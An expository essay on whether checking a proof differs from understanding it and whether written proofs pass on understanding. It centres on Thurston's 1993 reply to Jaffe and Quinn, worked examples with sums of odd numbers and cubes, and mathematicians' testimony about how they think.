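# Mathematical understanding beyond formal proof, and whether written steps transmit it

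## Checking a proof and understanding it

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true. Checking a proof means confirming that each step follows from what came before, while understanding it means grasping why the result holds. Mathematicians often report that they have checked a proof but still don't understand it. Many add that people pass on understanding mostly through talk, pictures and shared work, and only poorly through written proofs. The best-known advocate of this view is the geometer William Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*.

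For centuries the distinction mattered little in practice, because a person had to read a proof to check it. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), an essay on tacit knowledge and AI, human readers gained understanding as a by-product of checking, while a proof-checking program confirms the result without that understanding. The difference became hard to ignore in November 2026, when a machine-checked proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while mathematicians were still working out a full exposition. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) calls this gap "understanding debt".

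### The vocabulary

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements in a formal language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Stepan Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) restates David Hilbert's version, in which the only rule is that a statement B may be added if the list already contains A and "A implies B". Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in that form.

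Journals print *ordinary proofs*, which are written in prose and symbols and leave some steps for a trained reader to fill in. In *As Thurston Says?*, Hanna and Larvor describe a printed proof as a series of instructions from which readers build their own argument. The shortest one they know of consists of the words "diagram chase". Only a specialist would know that this means following the arrows in a diagram to reach the result.

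People or AI systems write formal proofs in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean that checks every step. It guarantees only that the derivation is correct. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that a proof assistant will certify a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem from the one intended. For example, if someone enters a statement about even numbers when the theorem was about all numbers, Lean accepts the proof, but the intended theorem remains unproved.

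*Understanding* here means not only knowing that a result is true but also grasping why, in a way that lets a person explain, adapt and extend it. The emphasis on abilities follows the logician Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematical Understanding* (2026); other philosophers define understanding differently.

Much of what mathematicians know is never written down. An *intuition* is a judgement about a mathematical question that a person reaches without conscious steps and may be unable to justify at once. Someone who notices that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 may feel sure that adding the next odd number will always give a square, without being able to say why. A *mental model* is the private picture, analogy or procedure a person uses to think about a mathematical object. For example, one person may think of n² as a square array of dots, and another as a symbol that obeys the rules of algebra.

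*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) may have found a case of it in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. They showed 38 research mathematicians pairs of proofs, drawn from nine proofs of the same fact about a cubic equation, and asked which proof in each pair better explained why the fact holds. When the researchers randomly split the mathematicians into two halves, the halves' ratings of the proofs correlated at about 0.95. The mathematicians plainly shared a standard, but it is unclear whether they could have put it into words.

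### The first n odd numbers

The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, all of them squares. The theorem is that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². The usual written proof is by induction, which means showing that the statement holds for n = 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next.

1. For n = 1 the sum is 1, and 1 = 1².
2. Suppose the statement holds for some n, so that 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n².
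3. The next odd number is 2n + 1. Adding it brings the total to n² + (2n + 1).
4. By school algebra, n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². So the statement holds for n + 1 as well.
5. It holds for 1, hence for 2, hence for 3, and so on without end.

The same theorem has a proof by picture, traditionally credited to Nicomachus of Gerasa, around 100 CE. The picture is one dot with L-shaped borders wrapped around it. Each digit in the array below stands for a dot and shows which border it belongs to.

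```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The square has one dot labelled 1, three labelled 2, five labelled 3 and seven labelled 4, sixteen in all. Enlarging a square of side n to side n + 1 takes a column of n dots at the side, a row of n dots along the bottom and one dot in the corner. Together these make 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number.

Sangwin and Tanswell (2023), in *Developing new picture proofs …*, compare a collection of proofs of this theorem and ask which share an idea. The induction proof and the bordered-square proof do, because both use the fact that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which means that the differences between successive squares are the odd numbers.

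A reader can approve all five steps of the induction and miss this. Multiplying out the brackets confirms step 4, even if the reader doesn't notice the role of 2n + 1. *Proof checking not line by line* (2020) reports Ashley Ahlin's comparison of such reading to following a chess game by checking that each move was legal. Henri Poincaré, whom Avigad quotes, made the same complaint in 1908, when he wrote that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, and feel that they have not understood until they do.

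### A question about cubes

Asking readers whether they understand a proof is not a reliable way to find out. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, gave about 150 undergraduates Georg Cantor's proof that no list, even an infinite one, contains every number between 0 and 1. The students rated their own understanding and then took a twelve-question comprehension test on the proof's meaning, structure and uses. Ratings and scores correlated at 0.48, which leaves roughly three quarters of the variation in scores unaccounted for.

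A problem whose answer is not in the proof tests understanding better. On one item of that test, students had to decide whether a list could hold all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, a case they had not read about but could settle with Cantor's trick. The study guide *How to read Mathematics?* (2026) similarly advises readers who wonder whether they have really understood to start doing mathematics with what they read.

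For the odd numbers, a suitable new problem is to take a cube of side n, made of n³ small cubes, and find how many more are needed to build a cube of side n + 1.

Someone who understood the picture can reason by analogy about cubes, with a shell in place of the border. Enlarging a cube of side n to side n + 1 takes a slab of n² small cubes on each of three faces that meet at a corner, a rod of n along each of the three edges where the slabs meet, and one small cube to fill the corner, which makes 3n² + 3n + 1. Starting from n = 0, the first four shells contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, which add up to 64, or 4³. The blog Futility Closet (2024) notes that these are also the numbers of dots in a series of growing hexagons, because each shell looks like a hexagon when seen along the cube's diagonal. Roger Penrose used the example in *Shadows of the Mind*, in a passage reproduced on the website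 Geometry Matters. He set the task of finding a sum of successive hexagonal numbers, starting from 1, that is not a cube, and set out to convince his readers that the search would never end.

Checking the induction line by line doesn't help with the cube, because its five steps concern only squares and odd numbers and don't show what to do next. But a reader of the induction may also solve the problem by noticing that step 4 works because 2n + 1 is the gap between consecutive squares, then looking for the gap between consecutive cubes. Expanding (n + 1)³ − n³ gives 3n² + 3n + 1 in one line. For fourth powers, symbols work better than pictures. The gaps are 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1, which gives 1 + 15 + 65 + 175 = 256 = 4⁴, while few people can picture the four-dimensional shell. The question therefore separates readers who understood the idea from those who did not, whichever proof they read.

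Here, *transmission* means passing understanding to another person, as shown by what that person can then do on new problems. A student who remembers how to expand (n + 1)³ from school may answer correctly without having learned anything from either proof, so a fair test also needs people who read neither. A single wrong answer may also reflect weak algebra rather than a failure to understand the proof.

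Pictures are not self-explanatory either. Jamnik, Bundy and Green (1999), in *On Automating Diagrammatic Proofs of Arithmetic Arguments*, hold that people often perceive the insight more clearly in a diagram than in the corresponding algebra. But the 38 mathematicians in the study by Mejía Ramos and colleagues ranked the visual proof eighth of the nine. Relaford-Doyle and Núñez (2020), in *Characterizing students' conceptual difficulties with mathematical induction using visual proofs*, showed the bordered square to two groups of undergraduates. Most of those who knew formal induction had difficulty using the picture to justify the theorem. They in effect had to transfer what they knew to a new setting, and the researchers conclude that their grasp of induction was tied to the algebraic routine. Students without that training generally took the picture as a few examples of a pattern that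 they expected to continue, without seeing that it had to.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of mathematical understanding often start from the claim that checking a proof is not the same as understanding it, then conclude that text alone does not transmit understanding, and from there that personal contact does. None of these three claims implies another.

Mathematicians can check a proof without understanding it. A favourite example is Don Zagier's very short 1990 proof that every prime number one greater than a multiple of four is a sum of two squares. Confirming its steps takes only basic facts about sets and about functions that are their own inverses, yet *Beyond World Models* (2025) reports that many mathematicians who verify it easily struggle to understand it. Their difficulty does not show what would help them, which could well be another page of text.

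*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* reports that three days after the Riemann proof was certified, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open collaboration among mathematicians, to digest it. One of the project's stated goals was a human-readable proof, which suggests that the organisers think writing can help convey understanding.

The strongest form of the claim about text is that text cannot carry understanding. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) comes close to this, arguing that a machine-verified proof no human can read transmits only one bit, which is whether it was verified. Even if this is right, it applies only to unreadable text. The same essay describes a good proof as a message, so it is hardly an argument against writing in general. If "text" means everything on a printed page, including expository prose and diagrams, the strong claim looks false,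 at least for elementary mathematics, because one person who learns the bordered square from a book, without a teacher, and then works out the cube's shell is a counterexample. The claim is harder to dismiss if it is restricted to research papers.

A weaker version of the claim is that text conveys understanding slowly, so that a reader might need a month to get from a paper what its author could explain in an afternoon. Another is that text conveys understanding only to prepared readers. The words "diagram chase" fit that description, and so do the results with the bordered square. In an earlier experiment, *When does a 'visual proof by induction' serve a proof-like function*, most university-educated viewers of such a picture would extend the pattern to nearby cases it did not show, but what they concluded beyond that depended on training in formal proof. More time with the same paper will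 solve a problem of speed, but it may do nothing for a lack of preparation, where a different text might help. Sangwin and Tanswell mention in passing that when they used another picture proof of the odd-number theorem with students, adding two written sentences of explanation significantly changed how much it helped.

The claim that personal contact transmits understanding needs its own evidence, because a paper's failure to transmit it does not show that conversation succeeds, and some people leave lectures baffled. Personal contact also combines several things. The speaker draws, answers questions, notices puzzled faces and skips detail that a journal would require, and the listener has often read something beforehand. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), mathematicians pass on the content of a question through papers, seminars, examples and usage. Because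 that list includes both print and talk, it is hard to credit either one alone.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Hanna and Larvor argue that outsiders need mathematicians' own reports because research mathematics happens in offices, seminar rooms and people's heads. They also warn that experts can misread their own practice and disagree about it. A mathematician is fairly well placed to notice that she has checked a proof without understanding it, even though the students' self-ratings were only modestly accurate. If she claims that no paper could have taught her what a conversation did, she is guessing, because the claim covers papers that nobody has written.

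Philosophical argument can separate notions that people confuse, and one good example can show that checking a proof differs from understanding it. But argument alone cannot settle how much understanding a typical paper conveys, or how quickly.

Case histories deal with real research over years. A single success by readers who had only the text refutes the strong claim about text, but a failure does not prove it, because the paper may have been badly written or few people may have had a reason to work through it. The record probably also overrepresents failures, since a proof that nobody can follow causes a dispute and leaves documents behind, whereas a paper that people quietly read and use does not.

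Experiments come closest to testing transmission directly. A researcher can present the same proof to comparable groups as text or as a talk, give each group the same amount of time, and then set everyone the cube problem. But proofs that fit into such a session take minutes to read and the readers are mostly students, while the claims about text are mainly about papers that specialists may need months to absorb.

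## Thurston's account of how understanding is shared

Thurston wrote his essay to answer a criticism of how he had published his work, made in Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (*Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, July 1993). Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, were worried about a trend towards mathematics without proofs, which they traced partly to physicists working on string theory and related subjects. They called speculative and intuitive work "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics. In their view, proof plays the role in mathematics that experiment plays in the sciences. It makes claims reliable, and the work of finding a proof often turns up something new.

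Jaffe and Quinn welcomed speculation that was labelled as such, but objected to mathematicians who presented it as established and took full credit. Mathematicians do not normally give credit twice for one result, so whoever completes the unfinished proof of a famous claim gets little reward. "Verifying a conjecture of X" sounds like more of an achievement than "filling in the details of a theorem by X". Careful workers therefore stay away, and the subject becomes what Jaffe and Quinn call a "dead area". They proposed that mathematicians write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" when a proof is incomplete, and that whoever supplies the rigorous proof receive a major share of the credit.

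Jaffe and Quinn used Thurston's geometrization theorem, a result about three-dimensional spaces, as one of their cautionary examples. They called it a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints, and complained that he had never fully published the proof. They wrote that for many investigators the claim "became a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

Thurston submitted his reply to Jaffe and Quinn in October 1993, and the *Bulletin* printed it in 1994. He thought they had placed his work on a scale from speculation to rigour, and that this scale left out most of what mathematicians do.

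### Understanding as the product

Thurston begins by asking how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He avoids asking how they prove theorems because that question would assume that they share a uniform, firmly established practice of proof, and that progress consists of proving theorems.

Thurston gives two examples of what people want. The first is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thinks the controversy came from a wish for a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. That can't be the whole explanation, since in Atiyah and colleagues' *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* his own doctoral supervisor,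 Morris Hirsch, went through the errors found in the proof and asked whether it counted as a proof in the usual sense. In the second example, people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for the list.

Thurston rejects what he calls the definition-theorem-proof model. In this model, which he admits is a caricature, mathematicians start from a few structures and some axioms about them, state questions as formal propositions, and look for a chain of deductions that proves or disproves each one. The model does not explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn add speculation to it, which helps explain this, but Thurston complains that the expanded model still makes mathematics a matter of output, as if there were a "production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He would measure success by whether people can think more clearly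 and effectively about mathematics.

Thurston concedes that this sounds almost circular. It is also partly a judgement about what mathematics is for. A reader who thinks the main product of mathematics is reliable theorems could reject that judgement and still accept his later claims about communication.

### Seven ways to think of a derivative

Thurston illustrates how differently people understand the same thing by listing seven ways of thinking about the derivative, which measures how fast a function is changing. The table gives his names for them on the left and applies each one to the function x² at x = 3.

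| Way of thinking | For x² at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | An infinitely small change in x changes x² by about 6 times as much. |
| Symbolic | The rule for powers turns x² into 2x, and 2 × 3 = 6. |
| Logical | For every ε > 0, the ratio ((3 + h)² − 9)/h is within ε of 6 whenever h is not zero and lies between −ε and ε. |
| Geometric | The line that touches the curve at the point (3, 9) has slope 6. |
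| Rate | Something that has travelled t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t = 3. |
| Approximation | For small h, the best straight-line estimate of (3 + h)² is 9 + 6h. |
| Microscopic | Under stronger and stronger magnification, the curve near (3, 9) looks more and more like a straight line of slope 6. |

All seven give the answer 6, and a formal treatment needs only the third. Thurston says they are ways of thinking rather than rival definitions, and that the differences between them start to disappear when someone translates them into precise, formal language. He remembers learning each one as something new and working to reconcile it with the others.

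The list could go on indefinitely, and Thurston skips ahead to entry 37, which defines the derivative as the "Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle" that gives the connection form for the only flat connection in which the graph of the function is parallel. Roughly, a vertical line stands over every point x, and a rule determines what counts as staying level from one line to the next. If the rule makes the function's graph count as level, the derivative is the amount by which that rule departs from the ordinary one, where level means horizontal. For x² at x = 3, the new "level" rises at a rate of 6 per unit moved. A specialist may find this the clearest entry of all, but as Thurston writes, "one person's clear mental image is another person's intimidation".

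A reader who knows some calculus can understand the first seven entries in Thurston's list of ways to think about the derivative just by reading them, but an author who prints only the logical definition leaves out the other six.

Thurston links these ways of thinking to separate mental faculties and names six: language; vision, with the senses of space and motion; logic; intuition, association and metaphor; trained responses, such as setting out a long multiplication; and a sense of process and time. His evidence comes from introspection and teaching. He suggests that calculus students write "x³ = 3x²" when they mean that 3x² is the derivative of x³ because "=" is the only symbol they have that works as a verb. He also says that many excellent mathematicians don't know the standard formal usage of "for all" and "there exists", although they carry out the reasoning that those phrases encode.

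People take in pictures easily, but according to Thurston they have no good built-in way of turning a spatial idea back into a drawing. As a result, mathematicians put fewer and poorer figures in their papers than they have in their heads. He held to this view of the mind for the rest of his life. The American Mathematical Society's obituary (AMS, 2012) quotes him as calling a "whole-mind approach" vastly more effective than manipulating symbols alone.

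### Minutes, an hour, days

Thurston writes that when someone proves a significant theorem, one specialist can often explain the solution to another in minutes. Explaining the same proof to a group of specialists takes an hour's talk. The written version is a 15- or 20-page paper, which takes them a few hours or perhaps days to read and understand. An eight-hour day of reading is almost fifty times as long as a ten-minute conversation.

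Thurston explains the difference by how people communicate in each setting. Two people talking use gestures, drawings, sound effects and body language, and because each can interrupt the other, they spend their time on whatever is causing trouble. Seminar speakers are more formal and tend to follow an unrealistic outline, while the audience often doesn't ask the questions on most people's minds. Papers are more formal still. Their writers translate ideas into symbols and logic, and readers try to translate them back.

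These times are an experienced mathematician's estimates, and the three formats don't convey quite the same thing. Someone who hears the idea in ten minutes has not checked the details, and may feel no need to because she could reconstruct most of them. The paper contains those details, so the extra time goes partly to reliability and not only to translating between ideas and text.

Speech can also fail to convey understanding. In Thurston's experience, most of the audience at an average colloquium, a talk for mathematicians from many fields, gets little from it. They may be lost within the first five minutes and sit silently through the other 55. He sees something similar in classrooms, where students try to guess their teachers' mental models while the teachers go through the official material. Conversation works quickly within a subfield because its members have already learned, largely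 through informal contact, to copy one another's ways of thinking. On his account, shared background explains much of the success that people might credit to talk.

Background also changes how people read. When Thurston reads a paper in a field he knows, he looks for the thoughts between the lines. He may recognise several paragraphs as the formal apparatus for a familiar idea, and he often feels that writing it out himself would be easier than working out what the authors wrote. He compares this to buying a toaster with a 16-page manual. Someone who already understands toasters may just plug it in, while a newcomer needs the manual more. In mathematics, however, Thurston says that the patterns insiders recognise as idioms are little help to outsiders and often mislead them.

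He thinks this causes a drift towards formalism over a generation. A group of mathematicians who meet regularly can keep a set of ideas alive for years, even though their papers put more emphasis on symbols and logic. Newcomers take what they read and hear more literally, and the formal machinery, which is easier to record, gradually displaces the other ways of thinking. Thurston sees two things that work against the drift. Younger mathematicians keep rediscovering the insights for themselves, and mathematicians sometimes invent a good name, which helps readers as much as listeners. The word "manifold", for example, replaced a long passage about equations whose solutions could be described with coordinates near any particular solution, but not with one set of coordinates for all of them.

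### Foliations and three-manifolds

Thurston supports his account by comparing two periods of his career. In both, he worked on manifolds, which are spaces that look flat at close range, as the earth's surface does to someone standing on it.

Thurston's first subject was foliations, which divide a manifold into layers. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (Ohshika and Papadopoulos, 2020) quotes a lecture in which he described a foliation as "a manifold made out of a striped fabric", with infinitely thin stripes and no space between them. He began working on foliations as a graduate student, when the subject was attracting a lot of attention, and quickly proved a series of major theorems, including one that settled which manifolds have a foliation. He published the most important results. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other not to go into foliations, and graduate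 students stopped studying them. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

Thurston gives two reasons why mathematicians left the study of foliations after his early work. First, he wrote his papers in what he calls a conventional, formidable style. They relied on background that was not standard in so young a subject, and they recorded his conclusions without the reflection that had led to them. He also included cryptic remarks that most readers found mysterious, such as that the Godbillon–Vey invariant, a number attached to a foliation, measures its "helical wobble". The second reason concerns what was left for others to do. He had supposed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted personal understanding and, in a system that rewards theorems, theorems of their own.

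Thurston then turned to three-manifolds, in which every small region looks like ordinary three-dimensional space. He had spent years developing an intuition for their connection with hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Most topologists regarded that geometry as an obscure side branch. He proposed the geometrization conjecture, that every three-manifold can be cut in a standard way into pieces, each with one of eight kinds of geometry. Two or three years later he proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds, and this was the theorem that Jaffe and Quinn complained about.

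Thurston concentrated on what he calls infrastructure, the concepts and ways of thinking that people need to make sense of the proofs. He wrote notes for a graduate course, tried to put his real thoughts into them, and sent instalments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many of them ran seminars on the notes. They typically told him that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that their seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

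In 1980, a summer workshop at Bowdoin College brought together specialists in several of the fields the proof drew on. Thurston found that he could explain some parts to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts would need an hour's lecture before they began to understand. The reverse was true for other parts. Many more should in principle have taken two minutes, but nobody in the audience had the background to follow them in less than an hour.

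He also wrote papers containing substantive parts of the proof, and got almost no feedback on them. He was slow to publish proofs of other theorems he knew how to prove, which gave other people a chance to earn credit. He reports that by 1993 quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and it was thriving. He concludes that they had needed his ways of thinking more than his proof.

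### What else differed between the two fields

Other people who knew the work say more simply that Thurston had solved the main problems in foliations. Ohshika and Papadopoulos write that in five years he obtained all the general existence results anyone had hoped for. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, say much the same, and add that this eventually led the foliation group at Orsay, near Paris, then a major centre for the subject, to disappear. IPM's notice of his death, *William P. Thurston, 1946-2012* (2012), likewise describes an area that "seemed to be finished".

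Thurston denies that the subject was exhausted, and he is right. In the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field, he called for more work and warned that his method made the resulting foliations hard to picture. A seminar in Lille went on studying the Godbillon–Vey invariant, and one of its members, Gérard Duminy, found a proof that it vanishes under a broad condition. Vlad Sergiescu, who joined that seminar in 1976, tells Laudenbach and Papadopoulos that the "helical wobble" was an inspiring picture, so the remark was not cryptic to everyone. *Problem List on Foliations and Diffeomorphism groups* (2025), which grew out of a 2024 conference, still lists prominent open problems and reports significant progress over the past decade. But students choose a field by what they believe is left to do in it, so the mere appearance that foliations were finished could have kept them away, however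 well Thurston had written.

Separate evidence indicates that the papers were hard to follow. Valentin Poénaru, who was at Orsay, recalls that several mathematicians tried to explain Thurston's theorem on foliations with layers one dimension lower than the manifold, but always got stuck before reaching the main point, until Robert Edwards made it clear in a set of lectures. Thurston had already shown little patience for such explanation as a student. According to Ohshika and Papadopoulos, when a journal's referee asked him to explain more in the paper based on his doctoral thesis, he withdrew it.

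Still, a forbidding style doesn't always drive mathematicians away from a field. André Haefliger's 1958 thesis introduced a very general version of foliations. A reviewer, Richard Palais, complained that readers first had to get through some twenty-five pages and several hundred definitions, which he expected to discourage many people who would otherwise have been interested. But the idea became central to the study of foliations, which was flourishing when Thurston entered the field.

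The two fields also offered newcomers very different prospects. In three-manifolds, Thurston had left the largest question open. His geometrization conjecture, which includes the famous Poincaré conjecture, then more than seventy years old, remained unproved until Grigori Perelman's work of 2002. Thurston had therefore changed his writing style, left more credit for others and offered a much bigger unsolved problem at about the same time. He was also better known and working where several established fields met. We can't tell from two episodes in one person's career which of these differences mattered most.

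A useful third case would be a field with plenty of open problems but writing that few people could follow. Jaffe and Quinn give a close example, Henri Poincaré's 1895 founding paper on topology. They say that fifteen or twenty years passed before real development began, because he had claimed too much and proved too little. Hirsch disputed this history, but if it is right, a field needs more than good problems to grow quickly.

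The success in three-manifolds is also weak evidence that talk conveys understanding better than text, because most of the 1,200 people on the mailing list first learned the work through written notes. A book that grew out of the notes later won a prize from the American Mathematical Society. The citation, which MacTutor's *William Paul Thurston* reproduces, calls the book nearly unique in "the intuitive grasp of subtle geometric ideas that it provides". If anything, the comparison supports a different kind of writing, with more explanation of how to think and less emphasis on finished theorems.

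The French recollections include one case where personal contact worked. In 1976–77 a seminar at Orsay studied an outline of Thurston's results on surfaces that stated the theorems without proofs. The group got stuck on how to attach a boundary to a certain space of geometries, and suggestions from specialists in that space didn't help. Poénaru recalls that in 1978, at a meeting in the Swiss Alps, Thurston gave them the right hint in half an hour. The members then finished their book, which inspired many young topologists. However, they had already spent a long time on the problem, and the outline had not contained what they were missing.

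Michel Boileau had nearly the opposite experience. When he attended Thurston's 1984 lectures at Durham, the objects and methods were completely new to him. By his own account in Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, he understood the ideas only thirteen years later, when he and two colleagues began to write a complete proof.

Thurston's work on foliations shows what can happen to ideas that stay mostly in conversation. He lectured at Orsay in 1972 on a theorem about foliations with two-dimensional layers, but he never wrote up his original proof because he soon had a more general result with a somewhat more elementary proof. *Thurston's h-principle for 2-dimensional Foliations of Codimension Greater than One* (2015) reconstructs the original more than forty years later. By then many experts still knew the proof, but many others knew only that it existed. The paper was meant partly to salvage the original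 proof's ideas, some of which were missing from the published proof that had replaced it.

The history of three-manifolds is also evidence against Jaffe and Quinn, whose reasoning implies that a famous claim without a full published proof should stop work in its area. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, in an article that is admittedly a tribute, describe new groups in Strasbourg, Marseille and Toulouse, and report that Francis Bonahon proved a major conjecture from Thurston's lecture notes. Jaffe and Quinn's complaint may still fairly describe what individual readers went through. *Bill Thurston, 1946-2012* (2012), an obituary on a Columbia University website, mentions criticism that Thurston's failure to write up full proofs made it hard for others to enter the field. Armand Borel, who also replied to Jaffe and Quinn, thought the lack of solid proofs had probably harmed Thurston's programme.

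### How far Thurston goes, and the reply

Thurston's essay is a favourite source of quotations, and its qualifications are easy to lose. Hanna and Larvor question this use of famous mathematicians. Thurston says he does not want to weaken the standard of proof. He wants mathematicians to take more care and to make their proofs so clear and simple that any weakness is easy to spot. Nor does he criticise formal proofs. In 1993 he considered them out of reach and mostly irrelevant, but he called formalising mathematics by computer very worthwhile, and he correctly expected interactive programs for it to become ordinary tools for mathematicians.

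Thurston also limits the claim by field. He says it is often hard to write a document that reflects how people think in geometry, but not necessarily in more algebraic or symbolic subjects. He has the impression that in some areas documents come much closer to "carrying the life of the field". His essay is therefore mainly a report on geometry and topology by an unusually visual thinker.

As a student at Berkeley, Thurston became suspicious when he found that experts relied on facts with no known written source and knew some published theorems to be false. But when he asked, people could explain or send him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge is held in the minds and social life of a community, and that written documents support it but "were not really primary". His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993. Experts soon believed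 it was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

Jaffe and Quinn discussed that example in *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*. They pointed out that the same experts had been careful to say that only the details could be authoritative, and that the details were still inconclusive in December 1993. Jaffe and Quinn held that the written documents "really are primary". Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof in 1994. The experts had judged the ideas well, but the proof was still incomplete when they did so.

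Jaffe and Quinn's main objection is that understanding has levels. They write that Thurston describes the level a teacher might want students to reach, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to apply or develop it. They agree that papers are a poor introduction, but also call them "the whetstones which give the final edge to mastery" and a last resort for anyone who has no other way to learn. Boileau's story supports this view, since working out a complete written proof gave him what the lectures had not. Bonahon's theorem fits less well, because the notes had evidently taken some readers beyond appreciation. Jaffe and Quinn also misread Thurston at one point, taking him to recommend less emphasis on rigour when he had explicitly denied this.

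They also call Thurston "a mathematician of extraordinary power" and warn that he should be careful about generalising from himself to others. He may get all he needs from informal channels, but most mathematicians rely on the literature, especially those who work far from the main centres or come to a subject a generation later. Thurston's essay offers some support for this. He says that he learned much of his mathematics alone, with private mental models that were foreign to most of his colleagues, and participants in seminars that spent three weeks on one section of his notes asked him for more detail. A gifted reader's habit of skipping the formal passages is therefore poor evidence about ordinary readers. The warning has less force against his observation that audiences get lost at colloquia, because those audiences consist mostly of people without his gifts.

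Thurston and his critics Jaffe and Quinn largely agreed about credit. Jaffe and Quinn endorsed his complaint that the emphasis on credit for theorems holds mathematics back, and wrote that people who supply speculative ideas must see themselves as part of a team and share the credit. Thurston says he left room for this sharing in three-manifolds, the field where they had accused him of putting up a roadblock.

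## Other mathematicians' testimony and its weight

Jaffe and Quinn told Thurston not to generalise from himself. Many other mathematicians report the same gap between how they think and what they write, which weakens that warning considerably. But they disagree about whether the gap matters to readers and whether conversation closes it.

### Hadamard's inquiry

In 1902 the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* printed the first half of a questionnaire on mathematicians' working habits by the psychologists Édouard Claparède and Théodore Flournoy. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard found the replies disappointing, writing that most came from "alleged mathematicians whose names are now completely unknown". According to *Mathematicians on Creativity*, a collection that grew out of Peter Liljedahl's doctoral research, Hadamard reworked the questions and put them to people of undisputed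 prominence. He published his findings in 1945 as *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*.

The best-known reply came from Albert Einstein. AKBAN's *Weekend quote* reproduces part of it, in which Einstein says that the elements of his thought were visual and sometimes muscular. He had to search for words "only in a secondary stage", once he could repeat the associations at will. This is good evidence that he did not think in sentences. But Einstein was a physicist describing how he made discoveries, and it doesn't follow that his readers lost anything because the words came later.

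The replies about reading are more relevant. The 1902 questionnaire included a question about whether mathematicians liked to read their predecessors or preferred to study problems directly. Hadamard reports that most respondents preferred to rediscover earlier work for themselves, as he did. Jules Drach, whom he questioned separately, always wanted to go back to the form in which a discovery had first appeared to its author. Hadamard compares him to Évariste Galois, who as a schoolboy hated algebra textbooks because he found no trace of the inventors in them. Drach evidently relied on texts, though he was particular about which ones. The majority's habit doesn't clearly support either side of the argument, since a reader who rediscovers a result takes a hint from the page but comes to understand it by working it out.

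*Mathematicians on Creativity* reports a 2002 survey that put some of Hadamard's questions to winners of the Fields Medal and other prizes, and to members of three national academies. Elwyn Berlekamp replied that he learned mostly from conversations and at the blackboard, where he picked up enough hints to reconstruct a version of the result himself. He called himself "not very good at learning by reading" but regarded himself as an exception, saying that most of his colleagues and students were far better at it.

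### "Thinking and explaining"

In 2010 Thurston asked his colleagues on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, about the gap between how they think about mathematics and how they explain it.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered that he often imagines a proof as a game against an opponent. For example, the logical definition of the derivative, applied to x² at x = 3, uses the ratio ((3 + h)² − 9)/h, which simplifies to 6 + h. The opponent names a tolerance, say 0.01, and the player must name a range for h that keeps the ratio within 0.01 of 6. The player can win by choosing values of h less than 0.01 from zero. Repeating the opponent's number in this way works for every tolerance, which proves that the derivative is 6. Tao said he could share this image easily with collaborators but not always with wider audiences,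 though his written answer conveys it in a few sentences.

Other images were harder to share. Tao once rolled around on the floor with his eyes closed to work out the effect of a gauge transformation, a change in how one describes a system. He doubted that he could explain this even to his closest collaborators. He wrote that none of his physical analogies appear in his published papers, although he tried to put some into a textbook. He found a "world of difference" between explaining something to a colleague and to a close collaborator, who already has a reasonable idea of his mental model. On this account, shared background matters most, and speech alone doesn't supply it.

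Phil Isett described a simpler obstacle, which is that he feels some pressure to hide how often he relies on geometry. To differentiate x³, he would draw the shell from the puzzle about cubes and observe that its three slabs make up most of the volume. Isett sees no real difference between the picture and the algebra, but only the algebra counts as a proof. Custom is keeping the picture out, since a printed page could show it perfectly well.

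Mariano Suárez-Álvarez doubted that such images help anyone else. For him, resolving a singularity (roughly, smoothing out a sharp point or crossing in a geometric object) makes a clicking sound. He saw no use in telling people so, and other mathematicians' images had misled him. He thought we can communicate "what we know, not what we understand". If he is right, conversation cannot transmit understanding any more than text can.

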